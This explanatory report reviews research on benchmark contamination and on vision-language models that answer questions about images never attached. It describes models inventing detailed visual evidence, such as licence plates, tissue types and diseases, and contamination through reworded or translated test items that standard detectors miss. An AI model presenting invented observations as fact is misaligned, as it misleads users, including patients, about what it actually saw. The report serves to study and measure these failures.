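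Training on reworded copies of some test problems can also raise a model's scores on problems that weren't copied. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When copies made up only about 4 in 10,000 training items, which the researchers estimated to be the natural rate, accuracy on the uncopied half still rose by 10–11 points. Accuracy on a related test didn't rise, although Olmo did little better than chance on it to begin with. A test for recall of individual problems can't detect such a gain, because the model has learned something about the type of problem.

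Translation removes the shared words altogether. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reported that word matching and ordinary searches by meaning both missed translated test items, yet training on those items raised scores considerably. Only search models trained on several languages could find the translations. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) found the same weakness in tests of the models themselves. Checking whether a model could predict short stretches of the original items exposed direct contamination, but not training on translations.

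Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on Arabic translations of MMLU test items and then tested them in English. Accuracy rose for all four, from 57.7% to 69.0% for Mistral-7B. One standard detector, which looks for unusually confident predictions of the English text, did no better than chance at identifying the items. The comparison models received no Arabic data, so part of the accuracy gain may come from extra practice with this kind of question, but the detector's failure is clear either way.

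### Recalling a problem without its solution

A model may have memorized the text of a problem but not its answer. Given the first 80% of each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 17 endings exactly but gave only four correct answers. Some of the endings were probably predictable, since it also reproduced five of 30 from the 2025 competition, which took place after its release. Even so, it seems to have recalled about a dozen of the 2024 endings, far more than the number of problems it answered correctly.

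It is less clear what the model recalled on MATH-500. Once a model has restored the missing words from memory, it can solve the problem like any other. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had solved the 54.6% of problems it restored exactly at its usual rate of 72.2%, and got all the others wrong, it would have answered 39% correctly. It answered 53.6% correctly. Memorised solutions could account for the extra 14 points or so. The model may also have restored other problems almost exactly, or solved some from the first 60% of their text alone, and the problems it remembered may have been easier than average.

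Wu and colleagues noticed that the correct responses contained coherent solutions, and even Python code that looked as if it would work, though nobody had run it. They suggest that the training data included published solutions. That is plausible, but a model that recalled only the problem and then solved it would also write a coherent solution.

### Cutting off the reasoning trace

Lan and colleagues designed a test for memorised answers that doesn't depend on the wording of the problem. It leaves the problem whole and cuts off the reasoning trace. With open models, they start the response with words that introduce the final answer, so the model has to give it immediately. With closed models, they ask for only the answer.

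Some models can solve problems without writing out any steps, so a correct immediate answer doesn't prove recall. The researchers therefore also test a version of each problem with new wording and numbers. In the example above, the stack of books becomes 15 inches of notebooks, and the answer changes from 160 to 270. A model that works out its answers should do about equally well on both versions, while a memorised answer helps only with the original numbers.

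They tried this on problems the developers confirmed they had used for training, and on GSM1K, a set of school problems published after the models were trained. The table shows the models' accuracy without a reasoning trace.

| Model | Problems | Original | Reworded, same numbers | Reworded, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH, used in training | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH, used in training | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
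| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM1K, unseen | 23.3% | Not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM1K, unseen | 16.0% | Not tested | 18.3% |

On the training problems, much of the advantage remained after rewording but disappeared with the new numbers. Accuracy on GSM1K barely changed with new numbers, which suggests that harder mental arithmetic didn't cause the drop. The test also detected contamination in a model that the researchers had deliberately contaminated by training it only on reworded copies. That model answered 26.7% of the original problems correctly and 16.7% of those with new numbers.

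To express the strength of the evidence, Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the gap into a "Contamination Confidence":

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

confidence = B / (B + 1)

The formula applies when p is at most 1/e, or about 0.37. For larger values the confidence is 0.5, which means no evidence of contamination. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71. The confidence is an upper limit on the probability of contamination, assuming that probability was 50% before the test, so the actual probability could be much lower.

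Lan and colleagues also present the score as a measure of how severe the contamination is, but it depends heavily on the number of problems. In their data, accuracies of 28% and 18% gave a confidence of 0.58 with 50 problems and 0.79 with 100, so the gap in accuracy is a better guide to severity.

The researchers then audited models whose training data is unknown. With no trace, GPT-4o scored 38.0% on the original MATH-500 problems and 32.9% on versions with new numbers, which gave a confidence of 0.98. GPT-5.1 scored 39.6% and 37.6%, and this gap was too small to count as evidence. The researchers don't claim to know why the two models differ.

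Memorising answers doesn't necessarily raise a model's normal score. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B could write out its reasoning, it solved 95.8% of the GSM8K problems from its training data and 96.2% of the versions with new numbers. When it had to answer without written reasoning, it was more accurate even on reworded copies than on the versions with new numbers, by 9 percentage points. It had evidently memorised some of the answers, but it could solve nearly all of the problems without them.

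## Missing images and invented evidence

A model that has memorised the answer to an item can answer it without seeing the image. But vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, also answer questions about images that never existed, so they can't have memorised those answers. They often describe the nonexistent images in detail.

### Descriptions of images that nobody attached

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent leading models 200 questions about images without attaching the images. The questions covered 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and licence plates, and the prompts didn't mention that the images were missing. They call a confident answer to such a question a mirage, and every model they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave one more than 60% of the time on average.

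The invented details varied by model. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described the filtering units of a kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the branching fibres of heart muscle. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and reported 98 people in a crowd.

The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Its answers named diseases more often than normal findings, and the diseases included heart attacks and melanomas. The researchers falsely told the model that one image was attached, so the result applies best to software that tells a model it has an image when the upload has failed.

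The wording of the prompt had a large effect. Telling models to base their answers on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests, raised most of the rates to 90–100%. Models noticed the missing image more often in chat applications than through programming interfaces, but adding a line that announced an attachment removed that advantage.

GPT-5 classified an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty, even if it described nothing visual. A one-word answer such as "kidney" would count. The 60% figure therefore measures how often models answer without either caveat, and the share of answers that invent visual details may be lower.

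### Mirages and ordinary hallucinations

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. In their usage, a model hallucinates when it adds an unsupported detail to a real task, such as an object that isn't in the photograph it received. In a mirage, the model is wrong about the task itself, because it acts as though it had received a photograph when it hadn't. They add that a mirage may contain a correct answer.

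Correctness doesn't distinguish mirages from hallucinations, since hallucinated details are often true too. A mirage is also a hallucination under the unified definition of Liu, Gangal and colleagues, because its description of the image is false according to the input.

The boundary is also unclear when only some of the images are attached. If a question comes with four images and one fails to upload, a model that describes all four could be counted as inventing an image or as adding details to a real set. The distinction is still useful for detection, because software can check whether an image is attached without reading the answer, while finding an invented object in a real photograph requires comparing the answer with the photograph.

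Asadi and colleagues use the term more loosely in their benchmark tests, where "mirage-mode" means answering without the image. Most of those prompts ask for an option letter, which a model can choose from cues or general knowledge without inventing anything. Accuracy in this condition is a partial-input result, like accuracy from the options alone.

### The mirage score and chance

Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images and defined the mirage score:

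mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models scored 70–80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

The score ignores chance. Suppose a model gets 80% of a set of yes/no questions right with images and guesses blindly without them. It is right half the time without images, so its mirage score is 50/80 = 62.5%, although it can't answer a single question without the image. Using chance-adjusted accuracy in both places, with c as the chance baseline, gives:

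adjusted score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

The blind guesser now scores 0.

The adjustment clearly lowers GPT-5.1's mirage score on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 questions about microscope images. The model answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without images and 61.5% with images, for an unadjusted score of 71%. If every question had five options, as Asadi and colleagues describe, the adjusted score would be 57%. But Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) report in *MicroVQA* that random answers are right 22.0% of the time, so some questions must have fewer than five options. With that baseline, the adjusted score is 55%.

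The table applies the adjustment to two models. MedXpertQA-MM has medical questions with five options, and MMMU-Pro has university-level questions with four. The adjusted scores were calculated for this report from the published counts and accuracies, and do not appear in the study.

| Model | Benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
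| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

When the images are missing, GPT-5.1 keeps about half of its advantage over guessing, which means much of the original finding still holds. Gemini-3-Pro keeps a third or less.

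Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images was always higher than the extra accuracy that images added. This is not true of Gemini-3-Pro in their own counts. Its accuracy without images was 32.1% on MicroVQA and 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM, and images added 36.7 and 39.9 points respectively. The comparison means little on yes/no questions, because blind guessing gives 50% and images can then add at most 50 points.

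A high mirage score can also mean that a model makes poor use of images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from ten datasets. They compared accuracy on the questions a model answered both with and without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, images raised average accuracy only from 41% to 43%, for a mirage score above 90%. Images raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the same benchmark by about 40 points, so they must contain useful information that the five models mostly failed to use. A tight limit on answer length may partly explain this.

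A model is much less likely to guess the right answer by chance when a question offers no options. On DocVQA, which asks open questions about scanned documents, the five models averaged 12% accuracy without the images and 89% with them.

### A text-only model for chest X-rays

To see how well a model could do without images, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA. ReXVQA is a set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, the model beat all the vision-language models in their comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

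The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty. In *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases and got 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% right. Unlike the text-only model, they hadn't trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind. The comparison shows that a model can beat doctors on this test without the X-rays, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned more radiology than they have.

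The way Pal and colleagues made the questions probably explains much of the result. GPT-4o wrote the questions and all the answer options from radiologists' reports, and about 73% of the questions ask which findings are present or absent. A model that trains on enough of them can learn how GPT-4o words wrong options and which findings it tends to make correct. The model can also learn which findings are common in patients, which is real medical knowledge but doesn't help with an unusual X-ray. Pal and colleagues checked that the questions needed radiological knowledge and that a sample of them matched the images, but neither check would show whether a model could answer the questions without the images.

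As with the hypothesis-only models, the result proves that ReXVQA contains enough cues for a high score, but not that other models got their scores from those cues. Most of those models had no comparable training on the dataset. Training the same vision-language model with and without the X-rays and comparing the scores would be more informative.

### Filtering out questions that models answer without images

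Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which works in four steps:

1. Give every model in the comparison all the questions without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model gets right.
3. As an option, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training questions, and remove the test questions that it gets right.
4. Test the models with images on the questions that remain.

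They ran it without the optional step on GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. It removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, and they call the removed questions "compromised".

Lucky guesses alone would remove a large share. If n models guess independently on questions with k options, the filter is expected to remove:

share removed = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

For three guessers and four options, this is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. Ten guessers would remove 94%. The table compares the published results with two calculations that are not in the study. The first assumes that all three models guess blindly. The second uses each model's actual accuracy without images but assumes that the models' correct answers are independent.

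| Benchmark | Removed by B-Clean | Expected from blind guessing | Expected if correct answers are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77.0% | 52% | 79% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74.3% | 49% | 82% |
| MMMU-Pro | 75.3% | 58% | 85% |

The filter removed more questions than it would have if the models had guessed blindly, as we would expect from models that beat chance without images. But on MicroVQA, the sets of questions the three models got right overlapped hardly more than they would have if their answers were unrelated. If a fixed group of questions gave their answers away, the models should mostly have got the same ones right. The models could probably rule out an option or two on most questions and then had to guess, so the filter would remove a question when one of three half-informed guesses happened to be right.

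Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models. It flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, but they calculated that blind guessing would have flagged 69.9%. The actual figure can be lower because models sometimes declined or returned nothing, and because their answers may overlap. On open questions without a yes/no answer, where lucky guesses are rare, the rule flagged 17.5%, which is better evidence that those answers can be inferred from the text.

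A tester could reduce the effect of luck by asking each question several times with the options shuffled, then removing only the questions that a model gets right more often than it would by guessing.

### Why accuracy fell below chance

After filtering, GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, or 37 correct answers on the remaining 240 questions. Random guessing would get about 53 right on average, and 37 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

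The drop from 61.5% is partly caused by the filter, which keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without images. If GPT-5.1 ignored images and always repeated its answers, it would score 0% on the filtered set, whatever its accuracy on the full benchmark. The drop therefore can't be used to estimate how much of the original score came from something other than the images.

Repetition doesn't explain everything, though. With images, GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the 1,042 questions correctly, 37 in the filtered set and 604 among the removed questions. It had already answered at most 456 of those 604 correctly without images. The other 148 or more must come from the 346 questions that GPT-5.1 had missed without images but at least one Gemini model had got right. So with images, GPT-5.1 solved at least 43% of those 346, compared with 15.4% of the questions that all three models had missed.

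The 240 questions must differ in some way that affects models' answers even when the image is present. Some are probably very hard, and a few may have the wrong answer in the key. Others may have a wrong option that every model tends to choose, like "nine" in the ferry item.

Burgess and colleagues made such options likely when they built MicroVQA. GPT-4o had answered 93% of an early version correctly without images, so they used language models to rewrite the questions. One model answered a question and explained its strategy, and another changed the wrong options to defeat that strategy. They repeated this until the first model answered incorrectly, the question strayed too far from the original, or they reached a round limit. The rewriting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with images from 79.7% to 46.8%. Experts averaged 50.3% on the final questions, so many of them are hard for people too.

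A question that survives the filter therefore doesn't necessarily test vision. The models may have missed it because they needed the image, lacked the knowledge, or were misled by the text. Asadi and colleagues accept that the filtered scores are only relative and depend on which models take part.

Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5.1 also swapped places in the ranking on two of the three benchmarks. After filtering, they were only 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM (about ten questions) and 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro (about five questions). These differences are too small to show that either model is better.

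### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images, using two prompts. One still referred to an image. The other added that the image had been removed and asked the model to take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower with this addition on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two. If the addition had no effect, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times.

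They conclude that a model relies on knowledge it can state openly when it has to guess, but also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it acts as though it had the image. In support, they found that Gemini-3-Pro did better on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark, which may have helped it recall items or apply habits learned from similar ones. But GPT-5.1 received the benchmark's name in both versions, so the name can't explain the gap between those two versions.

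The instruction itself might explain it. Besides revealing that the image is missing, the added text tells the model to guess, use its knowledge and give a written reason. It also contradicts the rest of the prompt, which tells the model to answer from the image. Any of these could make a model reason less carefully, or avoid choosing an option, even if the question contained no hidden cues.

Imagining an image may also help legitimately. For example, asking where a fracture is implies that there is one, and a model that pictures a typical case may combine such clues better than one that picks the most common answer. The model would then be inferring its answer from the remaining input, even though it wrongly presents the result as something it saw.

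Adding the sentences one at a time would show which of them lowers accuracy. A tester could also ask for a best guess on text questions that never had an image. If accuracy fell there too, the cause would be the request rather than the missing image.

People who build benchmarks often look for questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, but this will miss some that the model can answer under an ordinary prompt. It is safer to use both prompts and take the higher accuracy as the floor.

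### Two possible kinds of mirage inside the model

A model might also ignore an image it did receive, which is harder to detect because the model's description could have come from the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in two open models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input.

Each response was labelled by comparing it with the model's response to the same question without the image. It counted as a mirage if both gave the same answer in similar words, and as a non-mirage if the model without the image admitted that it couldn't answer. The questions were also reworded, and versions where the label changed were paired, so that a classifier couldn't rely on the topic.

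They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the basic probes were right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-32B-VL, compared with 50% for guessing. On MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA they were right 57–68% of the time. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses did worse in each case, but for Ovis on MedXpertQA the gap was just over one percentage point, with only 18 training examples.

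Probes that compared activations with and without the image reached 97%. This figure may be partly circular, because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. With a *spurious image*, the model forms an internal representation of a picture that doesn't exist and answers from it. With a *textual bias*, it answers directly from the question. They think the mirages in VQA-RAD are mostly spurious images, because its questions are short and contain few clues to the answer, and that the other benchmarks are harder for a probe because they mix both kinds.

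To test this, they had GPT-5-mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer each question. It judged the image necessary for 98% of the VQA-RAD mirages, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But the figure was 99% for VQA-RAD responses that weren't mirages, so it reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. Training a probe only on questions that need the image, or only on those that don't, didn't improve its accuracy either.

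They also measured how much the question's text helps a model, using what they call the Prior Harnessing Index:

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means that the question makes the correct answer more probable, even without the image. For Ovis, the average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. These averages fit the proposal, but the question format could produce the same pattern. MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro list the correct answer among their options, which makes it more probable even if the question contains no useful clue.

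Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis. Confirming it would take an intervention, such as suppressing the supposed false image inside the model and checking whether the answer changes.

### Results on newer models

More recent models still answer when the image can't support an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a black image or an unrelated one. They report mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which have the right image, so their rates can't exceed 75%. The rates in the table are multiplied by 4/3 to give shares of the black and unrelated images only.

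| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that also asks whether the image fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |

These models can evidently recognise most unsuitable images when the prompt asks them to check. Weaker models improved much less when asked to check, and BLIP2-OPT-2.7B did not improve at all because it accepted every image.

The rates for the ordinary prompt are probably too high. The judge, GPT-4o mini, checked only for expressions of uncertainty, so it also counted accurate descriptions of the unrelated image as mirages. Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of this type with human labels for other models' responses. It caught 96% of the mirages that people identified, but people agreed with only 48% of its flags. A judge that was also given a description of the image did better, though people still agreed with only 60%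 of its flags.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading models on 2,079 questions and found that they rarely declined to answer under an ordinary prompt. When they did, it was because an image or text was missing. They tended to work around evidence that was degraded or contradictory.

The type of question also matters. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the images, their five models declined to answer an average of 49% of the questions in TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, but almost none in MicroVQA. This may be because TextVQA has open questions and MicroVQA has multiple-choice ones, and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one. How much the models needed the image seems a less likely explanation, because among multiple-choice questions alone there was almost no relation between how often models answered without the image and how much it would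 have helped them.

### Why training allows mirages

Ahmed and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives models little reason to look at images when the text already predicts the answer. Training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The extra penalty for the best model that ignores images, compared with the best model that uses them, is:

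H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

A model that ignores the image misses the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, that information amounts to 1 bit per question. If "yes" is correct 90% of the time, it amounts to only 0.47 bits, so the pressure to use the image is weaker.

The usual training data also contain no questions with missing images, so they don't teach a model to decline such questions. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model instead answers as if it had the kind of image that normally accompanies the question. Medical images tend to enter collections because they show something notable, which would explain why Gemini-3-Pro invented so many diseases. The formula describes ideal models and doesn't prove that real ones work this way, but a training experiment supports the point about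 missing examples.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages on 72.4% of black images before further training, and on all of them after training on questions with the right images. When the researchers added black images and trained the model to decline those questions, the rate fell to zero. The model still treated 91.6% of unrelated images as the right ones, so it had learned to recognise a black image without learning to check whether an image supports the answer. Adding unrelated images to the training reduced mirages to 6.1% across all the unsuitable images, but the model then declined 22.2% of questions with the right image, up from 1.6%.

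## Changing the evidence or the options to see whether the answer follows

A model that declines to answer when the image is black may still ignore a real image. Researchers can check this by replacing the image or passage with one that supports a different answer and seeing whether the model's answer changes to match. They also change the options to test how much a correct answer depends on them.

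### Why replacing evidence shows more than removing it

A correct answer without the evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the evidence when it has it. Replacing the evidence tests this. In the ferry item, the swapped passage supports "nine", but a model relying on memory or habit would still answer "seven".

A tester should count separately the answers that match the new evidence, those that match the old evidence and all others, because a fall in accuracy alone could mean that the model ignored the change or that the new evidence was harder to read. A model that keeps answering "seven" has probably ignored the new passage, but one that answers "six" may have used it incorrectly.

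Replacement also leaves the prompt in its usual form, so the model should be less likely to refuse. But the tester has to find a replacement that is as clear as the original and that the rest of the item doesn't contradict.

### Scoring both versions as a pair

The strictest way to score a replacement test is to give credit only if the model gets both versions right. With k options, a blind guesser is right on the original with probability 1/k and on the changed version with probability 1/k. If the two guesses are independent, the probability of getting both right is:

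1/k × 1/k = 1/k²

If a pair counts as correct only when the model answers both versions correctly, random guessing scores 25% with two options, 6.25% with four and 4% with five. A model that always repeats its answer scores 0%, because the two versions have different correct answers. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal this, since with two options the repeated answer is right on exactly one version of every pair, which gives 50%.

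The baseline changes if the two answers aren't independent. *VLM2-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can match objects across images, asks some questions in a positive and a negated form. A guesser that answers the two forms consistently gets both right or both wrong, so it has a 50% chance of getting both right. A guesser that knows the two answers must differ has k − 1 options left for the second answer. It gets both right with probability 1/k × 1/(k − 1), which is higher than 1/k² and equals 50% for two options.

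*MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) applied paired scoring to 176 pairs of medical images. Both images in a pair come with the same question and the same two options, but the correct option differs. The researchers looked for pairs of images that differ clearly but that a widely used medical image model represents in almost the same way. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and a radiologist checked and revised them.

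GPT-4o was right on 56.25% of the single images, but it got both images right in only 18.75% of the pairs. Sepehri and colleagues stress that this is below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o could still have learned something from the images. It usually failed to distinguish them, giving the same answer to both images in 132 pairs. In the other 44 pairs its answers differed, and it got both images right in 33 and both wrong in 11. A blind guesser would do that well less than once in a thousand attempts.

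The same counts show how the scores are related. With two options, every repeated answer earns one correct image out of two, so:

pair accuracy = single-image accuracy − (share of pairs with a repeated answer)/2

For GPT-4o, this is 56.25 − 75/2 = 18.75%. A model can therefore raise its pair accuracy by giving both images the same answer less often, even if it gets no more images right. This seems to have happened in *DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026), which had models compare each image with reference images. GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose to 27.8%, while its accuracy on single images fell slightly, to 55.1%. *DoubleTake* also shows the model both images of a pair together if it has given them the same answer. The method doesn't force the answers to differ, but a model could infer that they should, which would make 25% too low a baseline.

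### Questions that doctors thought needed the image

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research report the most detailed set of substitution tests on leading models. They first removed the images from quiz questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of these questions describe the patient, so a model can often answer them from the text alone.

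The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. The text is often only "What is the diagnosis?" and a list of five diseases. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7%, or 66 questions, without it. Random guessing would average 20%, or 35 questions, with a standard deviation of about five, so luck can't explain GPT-5's score without the image.

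Gu and colleagues suggest that the models relied on how common each disease is, learned associations or memorised answers. All of these fit the result, and memorised answers are a real possibility because NEJM's questions are online. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, so this figure doesn't show how well it could have guessed.

### Shuffling and replacing the options

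To find out what the models relied on, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options of the same 175 questions. In one test, they shuffled the options. In another, they replaced up to four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, and in a third, they replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Options | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
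| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Shuffled | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option becomes "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the drop after shuffling that models without the image rely on the position of the options, but the evidence is thin. GPT-5 lost ten correct answers out of 175 without the image and gained eight with it, and the researchers accept that the gain may be chance. The loss may also be chance, depending on how many answers changed in each direction, which can't be worked out from the totals. A net loss of ten would be hard to put down to luck if 12 correct answers became wrong and two wrong ones became correct, but unremarkable if 30 became wrong and 20 became correct. OpenAI's o3 lost 11 answers and Gemini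 2.5 Pro lost seven, but o4-mini lost none. Shuffling each question several times would settle whether the losses are due to chance.

Better odds of guessing correctly can explain the improvement with "Unknown", since a model that never chooses it has four diagnoses left instead of five. If GPT-5 answered 22% of the questions correctly without guessing, as the correction for guessing implies, and guessed the rest among four options, it would score 41.6%, close to its actual score of 42.9%.

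Replacing all the wrong options had a much larger effect. Without the image, GPT-5 fell to exactly the chance baseline of 20%. Whatever had helped it choose among the original five options must have depended on how they related to each other. That help could have come from inference or recall, as with the replaced MMLU options in the study by Cao, Pan and colleagues. Gu and colleagues call this dependence brittle, but a sensible reader would also score 20% after the replacement, because the text then contains almost nothing that points to the right answer.

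Accuracy with the image rose to 90.9% partly because the task became easier. If the photograph shows a rash, a model can reject four unrelated diseases of the heart, brain and bones without being able to tell one rash from another. The result is still good evidence that GPT-5 uses the image, which raised its accuracy by 71 points with unrelated wrong options and by 29 points with the original options. The model could evidently identify the kind of case, but often couldn't distinguish similar diagnoses.

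### Swapping the image

Gu and colleagues also picked 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended closely on visible features. They replaced each image with one showing a disease from the wrong options, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. These percentages can't all come from one answer to each of 40 questions, but they fit 120 answers, and the paper's examples have three replacement images per question.

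The paper takes the drop in accuracy as evidence that the models rely on learned links between images and answers and fail to revise their predictions. But a model that ignored the images and repeated its original answers would have scored close to 0% on the new key, and random guessing would have scored 20%. GPT-5 scored 51.7%, compared with 83.3% on the original version. It must therefore have answered both versions correctly in at least 35% of the pairs (83.3 + 51.7 − 100) and at most 51.7%, whereas random guessing would get both right in 4%.

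The paper doesn't total the errors that repeated the old answer, but it prints five models' answers to nine replacement images. Of these 45 answers, 18 were correct for the new image, 12 were the correct answer for the original image, and 15 were some other disease. Most of the errors (15 of 27) did not repeat the old answer. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the proportions may not be typical.

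The new images may also have been harder. The original images came from a journal that publishes them for teaching, while the researchers found the replacements with Google Image Search and checked by hand that each matched its label. When they showed an image labelled as a cerebral aneurysm, all five models chose Paget disease. It seems more likely that the picture was misleading or ambiguous than that all five models ignored it. Some models may also have seen the original images with their answers during training, which would raise their scores on the originals but not on the replacements. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may change the difficulty. Measuring doctors' accuracy on the replacement images would show by how much.

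The size of the drop is a poor measure of robustness. GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%, so it gets a perfect mark on this test in the paper's overall robustness score. GPT-5 gets a lower mark, although it identified more of the new images. A model that guessed blindly both times would also get a perfect mark.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a better control. It asks yes/no questions about chest X-rays and replaces each X-ray in two ways, once with another patient's X-ray that has the same correct answer and once with one that has the opposite answer. For the cases that the model originally got right, the score is:

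score = share of answers that change after an opposite-answer swap − share that change after a same-answer swap

If a model changes 70% of its answers when the correct answer changes, and 20% when only the patient changes, its score is the difference, 50%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers at random, because it changes half its answers in both cases. Without the same-answer swap, the random model would seem to follow the evidence half the time. A similar control for the NEJM questions would replace each image with another image of the same disease. If GPT-5's accuracy dropped by 20 points with those replacements, much of the 32-point drop would come from unfamiliar or less clear images.

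### Pairing a question with another question's options

A tester can also pair each question with the options from another question. The correct option is the one that answers the options' original question. Unlike showing the options alone, this keeps the prompt complete, and the wrong question makes it harder to infer the original one. A model that still picks the correct option must be using cues in the options or recalling them.

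Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used this control on small models that pick the option whose numerical representation is closest to the question's. Over 44 training runs, accuracy ranged from 24.9% to 56.1% with the right questions and from 22.7% to 26.7% with shuffled ones. The average with shuffled questions was 24.2%, close to the chance baseline of 25%. Mantha concludes that the models use the question and don't just favour options that are often correct.

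The first half of that conclusion is sound, because the options were the same in both conditions. The second half is less certain, because a mismatched question can lead a model to a wrong option and hide a preference that would have helped it with the right question. Chance-level accuracy on shuffled questions therefore doesn't prove that the options contain no cues.

Mantha also calculated how well a model could do without reading any questions, by always choosing the option that had most often been correct in the training data. This scored 28.1% on the test set. The best trained model scored 46.0%. Its 18-point lead over this baseline is a fairer measure of the question's contribution than its 21-point lead over chance. For a large language model, the equivalent comparison is with its own best score from the options alone.

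### Replacing the right answer with "None of the other answers"

Another test replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which is then correct because all the other options are wrong. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed this in *None of the Others* as a general way to separate reasoning from memorisation. A model that only associates the question with a familiar answer won't find that answer in the list.

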